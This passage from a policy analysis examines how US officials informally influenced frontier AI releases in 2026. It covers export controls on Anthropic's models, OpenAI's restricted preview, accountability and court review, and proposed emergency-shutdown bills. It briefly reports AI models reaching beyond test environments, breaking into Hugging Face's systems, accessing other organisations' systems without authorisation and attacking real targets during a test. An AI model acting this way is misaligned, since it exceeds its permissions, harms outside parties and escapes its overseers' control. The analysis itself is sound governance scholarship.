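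| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its own tests and AISI's | 245-page system card | None | Two months until a public version | About 200 organisations got the model first |
| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump, then his officials | Alarm about Mythos Preview | The order, but not the framework | No new power; old ones left intact | 60 days to write the framework | Government reviews before release |
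| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Amazon's jailbreak report and an unpublished evaluation | No technical evidence from the government | Export controls | 18 days from letter to lifting | Both models went offline; Anthropic made new promises |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | OpenAI's tests and CAISI's | OpenAI's system card | None invoked | 13 days | About 20 partners got the models first |
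| White House accord | Six companies and the White House | Incidents with AI agents | The accord and its deadlines | None of its own | Four months from signing to the last deadline | Promises of auditors and board oversight |

AISI published the most detailed government evidence but has had no publicly known effect on a release. Lutnick published no technical evidence, but two models went offline the same evening. Developers seem to have paid less attention to test results than to what officials might do next. Mythos Preview is the exception, because Anthropic published its evidence and limited its own release.

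### Five channels of influence

Information can change what officials and buyers do even if the developer ignores it. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview prompted the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Buyers have responded less, and American companies kept moving to Chinese models even after CAISI published critical reports on DeepSeek.

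A developer's public promises also have some force because it has a reputation to protect with customers, staff and investors, provided that outsiders can tell when it has broken one. A former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, applies that test to the accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and nobody can prove that a company has breached a statement of belief. The agreements CFIUS negotiates must by law be verifiable and enforceable. The December deadlines partly fix the problem, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor.

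Governments can offer or withhold contracts, information and early access. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that because the benchmark is classified, a developer must deal with officials to learn whether its model is covered. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the leading companies gain from this, since a closed circle of trusted partners helps protect their position. So far these circles have been short-lived, with GPT-5.6's lasting 13 days.

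The prospect of a later law can also make developers cooperate, either to avoid it or to shape it. Reddy cites the Council on Foreign Relations' view that American companies will probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". That motive should be stronger in Britain than in the United States, because a British minister has linked the voluntary arrangements to possible legislation, while Trump has ruled legislation out. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after he testified in 2023. OpenAI also says it wants mandatory evaluations. A company that wants a law has good reason to help build the practice that legislators may copy, as California's legislators did with the Seoul commitments.

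Fear of existing powers is the most forceful of these channels, and it works even when officials rarely use them. After Lutnick's order against Anthropic, a Commerce official cited his bureau's powers as a reason for other developers to submit models for testing. The Federal Trade Commission has since begun investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, said the government would pursue AI wrongdoing through the commission or the Justice Department (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

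### Why a voluntary request can bind

A developer that cares only about its own costs and benefits will comply with a request to delay a release when

*D* < *p* × *C* + *B*

Here *D* is the cost of the delay, *p* is the chance that officials intervene if the developer refuses, *C* is what that intervention would cost the developer, and *B* is the value of taking part, such as advance warning of officials' concerns.

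Suppose, for illustration, that each day of delay costs a developer $5 million, an intervention would cost it $500 million, and taking part is worth $20 million. A 14-day delay costs $70 million, so complying pays if 70 < 500*p* + 20, or if *p* is above 10%.

| Delay | Cost of delay | Complying pays if the chance of intervention is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | $70 million | 10% |
| 30 days | $150 million | 26% |
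| 90 days | $450 million | 86% |

With a 90-day delay, officials would have to make intervention almost certain. This helps explain why companies bargained hard over the review period in Executive Order 14409. The draft allowed up to 90 days, companies wanted 14, and the final order set 30, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*. David Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases (CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*). If officials test a model while the developer is still finishing its own checks, *D* is close to zero, and even a small benefit makes taking part worthwhile.

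The inequality holds only if complying removes the risk of intervention. If officials might intervene anyway, the decision depends on how much complying lowers that risk. Suppose the chance of intervention is 30% after a refusal and 25% after compliance. Complying then reduces the expected loss by only $25 million. With the $20 million benefit, the total is $45 million, which does not justify a 14-day delay. If complying lowers the chance to 5%, the expected loss falls by $125 million and the delay is worth accepting. Officials who punish cooperative companies therefore weaken their own leverage.

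### Testing the inequality on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its main new product, Fable 5, indefinitely, so *D* was very large. Commerce had never used export controls against a particular frontier model, so *p* probably looked small. Anthropic also had little to gain from agreeing, since the government had reportedly already tested the model. The inequality predicts that the company would resist. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei did resist requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Lutnick then replaced the request with an order backed by criminal and civil penalties.

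The episode also showed how large *C* could be. Bove notes that Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would worry about another shutdown as well as the sales lost during this one, so the company had a strong reason to promise earlier access to future models.

Two weeks after Fable 5 went offline, OpenAI faced a much less burdensome request. Altman expected a delay of a couple of weeks, and a person familiar with the company's thinking said it regarded the approval process as temporary (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). OpenAI had just seen what an intervention looked like. Techopedia adds that Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. If so, Altman had good reason to think that *p* was high, whether or not Lutnick mentioned a penalty.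 OpenAI complied, as the inequality predicts.

Both cases fit this explanation, but nobody outside the companies knows the true values, and OpenAI's behaviour has another plausible explanation. George Osborne of OpenAI told CNBC in the week Trump signed the order that the company would join the framework, according to *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*. This was before the action against Fable 5, so fear of Lutnick's powers cannot explain that decision, although it may explain why OpenAI accepted a customer list it disliked.

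The Pentagon dispute is a harder test of the inequality. Hegseth had named a penalty and a deadline, so *p* was high. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, far more than its Pentagon contract was worth. On money alone, it should have accepted Hegseth's terms. It refused because he wanted it to permanently give up two limits on military use, and it may also have expected the courts to overturn the penalty. Assigning a high enough value to those limits makes the inequality fit the refusal, but then it predicts nothing. The inequality is most useful for requests that take only a developer's time.

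### How a precedent forms

On 26 June OpenAI described the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as a "short-term step". Ten weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he declined to explain what that process involved. NDTV Profit reports that Altman acknowledged the review was optional and added, "But we of course did it".

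After an episode like GPT-5.6, other developers revise their estimates of what officials will do, and officials learn what they can ask for. Companies also assign staff and set aside time for reviews, which makes the next review easier. Even an order that officials soon lift can leave lasting burdens. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

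Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug company has strong reasons to behave well towards its regulator because much of its future profit depends on products the regulator has yet to approve. A good reputation can improve the company's chances of approval and shorten the wait. AI developers need officials' goodwill even more often. OpenAI, for example, released three flagship models between July and the end of November.

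A drug regulator can require specific tests and refuse approval, and Carpenter and Ezell argue that each power strengthens the other. The company does the tests because it needs approval, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to grant it. An AI developer can learn from earlier cases that officials expect to see its model, but not what result would satisfy them.

Without a written rule, officials can also extend a precedent beyond its original scope. When Trump signed the order, Sacks wrote that it would apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to incremental versions of existing models. Less than a month later, officials asked OpenAI to limit all three GPT-5.6 models. They could defend limiting Sol as "Mythos-like", but that reason does not apply to the weaker Terra.

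### How practice lapses

Trump ended the Biden administration's compulsory reporting on his first day back in office. Under Trump, officials stopped CAISI's public reports with an instruction and lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a letter.

The inequality shows why a practice that depends on what developers expect from the people in office can fade even if nobody formally ends it. If the officials who care most about a review leave, or stop following up refusals, *p* falls. In the illustration, at a 2% chance of intervention, accepting a 14-day delay is worth only $30 million to a developer but costs $70 million. Because the framework is secret and participants need not disclose a review, the public might not notice if companies stopped taking part.

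Just Security warned in June that the order might "come to nothing", as many of Trump's initiatives do. Reddy thought this unlikely because the government was already moving towards more control, and events through September supported that view. The next few months will be a better test. The White House set up its AI task force for 120 days. Counted from the first meeting on 15 October, that period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the accord's last deadline.

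Developers are more likely to keep a habit that also suits them commercially. OpenAI staged Astra's release without any publicly known request to do so. It told Forlini that the limited launch would also give it time to add computing capacity for a very large model. A company with that reason may keep staging launches even if officials lose interest.

### Did Anthropic and OpenAI get equal treatment?

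Lutnick ordered Anthropic to restrict its models worldwide and lifted the controls only after the company made promises about future models. White House officials asked OpenAI for a short preview, and OpenAI is not known to have made comparable promises.

Timing explains some of this difference. Fable 5 was already on sale when Amazon reported a jailbreak, so officials who wanted to restrict it had to get it withdrawn. GPT-5.6 had not launched, so OpenAI could start with fewer customers. OpenAI had also shown officials the model beforehand. Officials may have learned from Anthropic's shutdown that an export order was a clumsy way to limit a hosted model.

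Cooperation explains less than it first appears to, because Anthropic was also engaged with officials. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that by the end of June it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order. Bove, however, describes Amodei as more resistant to the administration's demands than other prominent technology executives.

Officials may also have been harsher on Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Before the export order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that officials could use their role in choosing early users against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Two courts later disagreed about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views. The evidence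 of retaliation in the export case is circumstantial, consisting mainly of that history and the government's failure to restrict other models that could find the same flaws.

Events after June count against a consistent bias. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during a British test. Neither incident led to a known export order. The Pentagon did reaffirm its ban on Mythos on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But that ban began with a contract dispute, so it is weak evidence of how officials judged the risks of the two models.

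Timing best explains why one company got an order and the other a request. It does not explain why Lutnick's order was so broad, or why officials never published evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models they left alone. Without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the officials can show whether the company was treated fairly.

### Where practice stops reaching

American officials have little influence over a Chinese developer that doesn't want their contracts or early access to their findings. CAISI can test its models and warn buyers, but it cannot expect the developer to delay a launch. Withdrawing Fable 5 did not take the ability described in Amazon's report off the market, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 also had it, according to Anthropic's tests.

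Britain has this problem with most frontier developers, because they are American. Its testers depend on companies that must also satisfy the US government, as the dispute over access in September showed. Countries without a testing institute have even less influence, and Reddy expects the American controls to make them more worried about relying on foreign models.

Downloadable weights also limit what officials can do through practice. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so officials would have to ask an American developer to wait before publishing them. But the White House framework excludes open models. Officials therefore concentrate on hosted models, where they can still act after release.

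This also limits what a delay can achieve. AISI thinks leading open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a 13-day preview can give defenders useful time. If officials restricted a hosted model for much longer than that lag, attackers could download an open model with similar abilities.

Practice has the least influence over models that developers use internally. The order's review period is tied to a planned release to trusted partners, so a company that keeps a model to itself has no release date to tie it to. Drug development is much easier to observe because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, American companies must register an experimental drug with the regulator while they study it.

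Internal models can still cause harm outside the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and that Anthropic reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it addresses this problem more directly than the order does, but the companies run the controls themselves.

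Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI used its GPT-6.2 models internally, under its own controls, before releasing them. GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That ability matters most inside a company that develops AI, but the order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities. If officials delay such a model's release, its developer can keep using it to build the next one.

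## Who answers for decisions made without a statute

By August 2026, critics on the left and the right were accusing the White House of licensing frontier models without asking Congress for the power. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes an approval agency for AI, called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise".

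### The charge of de facto licensing

The argument has four premises:

1. Congress has not authorised the executive branch to license AI models.
2. Officials nevertheless influence who gets a new model early and when everyone else gets it.
3. A developer that refuses an official's request risks a penalty.
4. Developers comply because they fear the penalty.

If all four are true, a developer needs permission in practice, whatever the process is called in the executive order. The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one.

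Congress has passed no licensing law, but there is good evidence that officials have influenced model releases. They approved early users for at least two models. Sam Altman publicly called it "bad news" that GPT-5.6 was starting as a limited preview "at the request of the US government".

The evidence that refusal brings a penalty is weaker. The Cato Institute infers from the withdrawal of Fable 5 that companies that avoid the tests will probably face retaliation. Yet it also reports Anthropic's claim that officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe. Lutnick's order followed a dispute over a jailbreak in a released product, so it is evidence of what can happen to a company that won't withdraw a model, not to one that declines a test. Jeffrey Kessler's warning to a House committee about his bureau's "tools" is better evidence, because he aimed it at companies that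 did not follow the order's path.

Developers complied only partly out of fear. OpenAI had agreed to join the framework before Lutnick acted against Anthropic, and it and Google later released models in stages without any known request to do so. "De facto licensing" fairly describes June and July 2026, but it is hard to know whether the term still fits because developers don't have to disclose their reviews.

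The Cato Institute also claims that the arrangement is in some ways worse than a real licence. It considers drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration slow and open to political abuse. But the agency has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a system set up by Congress would normally require public reasons and allow appeals. A licence also protects its holder, since a company can sell an approved drug until the agency withdraws approval through a set procedure. Anthropic reportedly had officials' consent to release Fable 5 but lost the product three days after launch.

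The administration denies the charge. It notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and it insists that companies decide when to release their models. Officials also defend keeping the rules informal and secret, arguing that this lets them update the rules quickly and prevents attackers from studying them.

Critics accept some of this. The Center for American Progress thinks another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, and suggests Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that officials must be able to take a model down before debating the decision, because some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible. But the need for speed only justifies giving reasons late. Lutnick kept Fable 5 under export controls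 for 18 days, and the government has still not published its technical evidence.

### Secret standards and favouritism

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño of Cato argues that a government test should give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If the model later fails, that opinion also helps businesses that relied on it judge whether the model or their own setup was at fault. A secret test by unnamed evaluators does neither. Londoño also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable after officials had let the model through, a question no published rule settles.

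Secrecy also makes favouritism hard for outsiders to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials clearing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The officials might also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's because the president's family had invested in the rival. There is no evidence that either has happened.

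Members of Congress have asked for the missing standards. In its June letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo requested the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the order against Anthropic and asked how Commerce would apply them in future. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) complained in August of "unpredictable oversight" and "opaque standards".

The White House could address most of these complaints without a new law. It could publish its criteria for trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed, and name the office that handles developers' questions. After restricting a model, it could publish a summary of its reasons within, say, ten days. It could also promise to run the same tests on comparable models. If officials had run those tests in June and published the results, the public would know whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models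 they did not restrict.

Deadlines would also help. If silence from officials at the end of the order's 30-day access period counted as no objection, a developer could plan its launch.

All these remedies depend on the officials who adopt them, and a president can drop published criteria as easily as adopt them. They would make favouritism easier to see, but voters and Congress would still have to punish it.

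### Companies that shape their own tests

Publishing the standards helps less if the companies being tested wrote them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that build and sell AI also design many of the evaluations. A company can then use the same test to advertise its model, show that it is safe and argue against regulation.

Abdu and Jacobs argue that describing evaluations in the language of technical standards gives them more authority than they deserve. NIST defines a standard as something that experts in a field develop by agreement and that a recognised professional organisation typically approves. Many AI evaluations have not gone through this process. They also often measure something narrower than their names suggest. For example, GPT-4 got a passing score on the bar exam, but practising law involves much more than that.

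AI companies have helped shape American policy at several points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies most likely to face reviews, reportedly sent the White House joint edits to its framework, which the public cannot read. In June, OpenAI also published a blueprint for a federal law under which CAISI would develop some of its test methods with the companies it evaluates.

Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines that blueprint line by line. Khan accepts that the government lacks the model access, methods and staff to evaluate frontier AI alone. But she thinks it could acquire them, so she sees working with developers as a choice made for speed. She warns that an agency that can revise its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best.

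Some of that influence is useful. A developer's engineers often know best how to get a model to perform at its full ability, and a tester who ignored them might underestimate what the model can do. But their influence becomes dangerous when they also help choose the pass mark.

Khan recommends the ordinary procedure for federal rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites public comment and explains its changes. Researchers and smaller companies could then challenge a test that suited the largest developers. Officials cannot publish a classified benchmark for comment, so the best substitute is probably a second team of outside assessors with security clearances.

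The government also needs money to test independently. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, an earlier House draft called the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget.

### Requests that nobody owns

Lutnick announced that officials had approved Fable 5's return, but about a week later a White House official denied that GPT-5.6 needed anyone's permission. Taking both positions lets officials claim credit for approving a reviewed model if it does well and say that the company chose to release it if it causes a disaster.

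Developers can shift blame too. Altman attributed the limited preview to the government, and if GPT-5.6 had later caused serious harm, OpenAI could have pointed out that officials had examined it first.

A simple remedy is to put every request in writing. The document would name the responsible official, the risk, the restriction and its end date. Officials could send it to the relevant congressional committees immediately and publish it, without the sensitive details, once the model was released to the public. For GPT-5.6, such a document would have shown what OpenAI had agreed to.

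Congress can also demand records. The five Democratic senators who wrote in August could not compel an answer because their party was in the minority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Committees can then subpoena emails and make officials testify about their phone calls. They would usually do so months after the release, though, and the White House could fight to keep its internal advice private.

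### Why courts have little to review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people challenge federal agencies in court, but generally only over "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would probably meet both conditions, since it exposed the company to penalties as soon as it took effect. The request to OpenAI probably fails the second, because it did not change OpenAI's legal right to release GPT-5.6. The request also came from White House offices. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the act, and offices that only advise him may not be agencies either.

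Even a formal export order is unusually hard to challenge in court. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, most decisions made under the 2018 export control law are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. A company would have to argue that the official had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that the decision was unreasonable.

A person who sues also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. OpenAI could show that the delay cost it sales, but it might be reluctant to sue officials whose goodwill it will need for its next model. A hospital that did not get early access might be more willing to sue, but it would have to prove that officials, not OpenAI, had left it out.

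The Supreme Court made that kind of case difficult in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure caused their injuries. A lawsuit over GPT-5.6 would face the same problem if OpenAI testified that it might have held a preview anyway.

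Judges normally review an agency's decision using the material the agency had at the time. If officials made a request by phone, there may be no such record. Courts may also have little time to act. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, and Legion's lawsuit over Fable 5 ended when Lutnick lifted the controls. Courts can sometimes hear a dispute that ended too quickly to litigate, but the plaintiff must show a reasonable expectation of facing the same action again.

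Formal licensing without a statute would be much easier to challenge in court than informal requests. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that federal agencies would need new legislation before they could require approval for AI models. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. An official who published a rule requiring developers to get his approval would probably lose in court, a risk he can avoid by making requests instead.

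### When pressure becomes coercion

The First Amendment gives some protection against informal pressure. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the NRA, the country's main gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

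The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten adverse action to punish or suppress its speech. To tell persuasion from a threat, the court considered Vullo's authority, her words, how the companies understood them and whether she had mentioned consequences.

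The request to OpenAI has some of the same features. Lutnick had power over exports, had just used it against a competitor, and reportedly warned Altman against an unapproved release. But nobody has reported that he mentioned a penalty.

*Vullo* is still of limited help to OpenAI because its rule protects speech, and if officials delayed a model because it could break into computers, they were not obviously trying to suppress an opinion. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people create with it, but not the weights. They would treat limits on release or API access as an "administrative prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it happens that courts allow if the procedure is fair.

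That classification could help a developer challenge informal requests. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required that film censors meet short deadlines and bear the burden of proof, and that a judge decide promptly. The White House process does not provide for a decision by a judge. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, and the police followed up. The court found this system unconstitutional even though the distributors were formally free to ignore the lists. A developer could rely on these cases only if a court accepted that releasing an AI model is enough like publishing a book.

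The protection would be much stronger if officials used a review to influence what a model says. The Center for American Progress fears that they might secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, and notes that Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". A threat to hold back a model because of its political answers would be much closer to *Vullo*. So would a threat against a company for its views on AI safety, which is what Judge Lin found in the Pentagon case.

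A developer that wins on the law may still not receive compensation. After *Vullo* returned to the appeals court, the judges held in 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. A developer could seek an injunction instead, but it would have to do so before the restriction ended, which leaves little time if the restriction is short.

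### Who could block a release under the 2026 bills

The bills before Congress and the drafts in circulation would replace this uncertainty with legal powers. They differ in who can block a model, what that person must show and where the developer can appeal.

| Proposal | Who can block a model | On what showing | Appeal or other check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for up to 45 days | Hearing at the Commerce Department; federal court in Washington for final orders |
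| Anthropic's draft, October | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | The judge decides before the order takes effect |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | None; the developer needs approval before release | None reported |
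| American AI Security Act | Federal government, after an NSA review | The developer has not followed the NSA's recommendations | Release allowed if the government misses its deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident | None reported |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Nobody; CAISI tests every frontier model | None | Release allowed if CAISI is late |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first of these in July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the release, development or internal use of a model, but only after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk with the same harm thresholds as California's law: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

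In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to rule on the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

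Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one. Lutnick's restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and under the Act he could impose and lift a similar order before any judge could hear a challenge. The bill exempts claims that the power itself is unconstitutional, but a claim that the Secretary had used it to punish a company for its opinions might not qualify.

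Even so, the bill would have improved on what happened in June. Lutnick would have had to state his preliminary reasons and his conditions for lifting the order, and send both to Congress within three days. He could not have issued a second provisional order on the same facts. On the public evidence, he would also have struggled to show that a few software flaws amounted to an imminent catastrophe when other models could find them too.

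The FRONTIER Act would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. But officials could avoid the rule by giving a different reason. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in June, and the White House could still ask for a preview because it doubted a model's safeguards.

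Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make the government persuade a judge first. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

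Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thinks the draft bill sets an absurdly high burden for getting a court order against a dangerous model. The department would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the draft would probably make such an order harder to get than it is now.

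Anthropic had an interest in these limits because Lutnick had shut down its two best models. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, acknowledges that someone who takes safety seriously might also want to limit emergency powers that a president could abuse.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a judge can order an employer to stop a dangerous practice for up to five days without first hearing from the employer. Going to a judge can therefore be quick, and the draft's main weakness is how much the government would have to prove. A law that let a judge halt a model for a few days on preliminary evidence, and required fuller proof for anything longer, would answer most of the objections on both sides.

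It is also unclear whether Anthropic's draft would have prevented June's events. CNA reports the draft would bar any other federal department or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, Lutnick could send the same letter again.

The remaining proposals differ in what happens if officials do nothing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, so a slow regulator would delay every release. Under the American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Khan notes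 that a similar deadline in OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's review only as effective as its staffing allowed.

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply after something goes wrong. Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a developer up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began in a test with an unreleased model.

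Under a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed but not introduced as a bill, Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

### Statutes that could lock in weak rules

A statute would make officials more accountable, but it could also make bad rules harder to change. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If a developer built an equally dangerous model below the threshold, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it. King, who supports the bill, wants officials to be able to lower the threshold too, and to cover any model that scores high enough on designated tests.

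The harm thresholds may already be out of date. Mowshowitz argues that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, though any reasonable person would want developers to report such an event. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, because developers would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government could then see a great deal but act only on very large events.

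Preemption, by which a federal law overrides state laws, could make a weak statute worse than none. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". Khan describes a similar risk in OpenAI's blueprint, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day but CAISI may need years to develop methods for measuring dangers such as loss of control. In the meantime, developers would face neither the state rules nor a working federal system.

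The July FRONTIER Act has narrower preemption, but it would still displace much of what the states have done. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as those the Act is meant to preempt. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined her revised bill. Hashim and colleagues report that neither SAFE nor MONITOR would override stronger state laws.

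King thinks the FRONTIER Act avoids the worst of the problem because it contains few technical standards. The Commerce Department would license private organisations to judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are adequate, and those organisations would update their methods as the technology changed. The department would also review its rules for developers' safety frameworks every year. These provisions would make the system more flexible, but the responsible official would first have to set up a new office and write three sets of rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to establish that office.

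Congress may not pass any of these bills soon. Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need dozens of Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act already has one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, which would be September 2028 if Trump signed it in March 2027.
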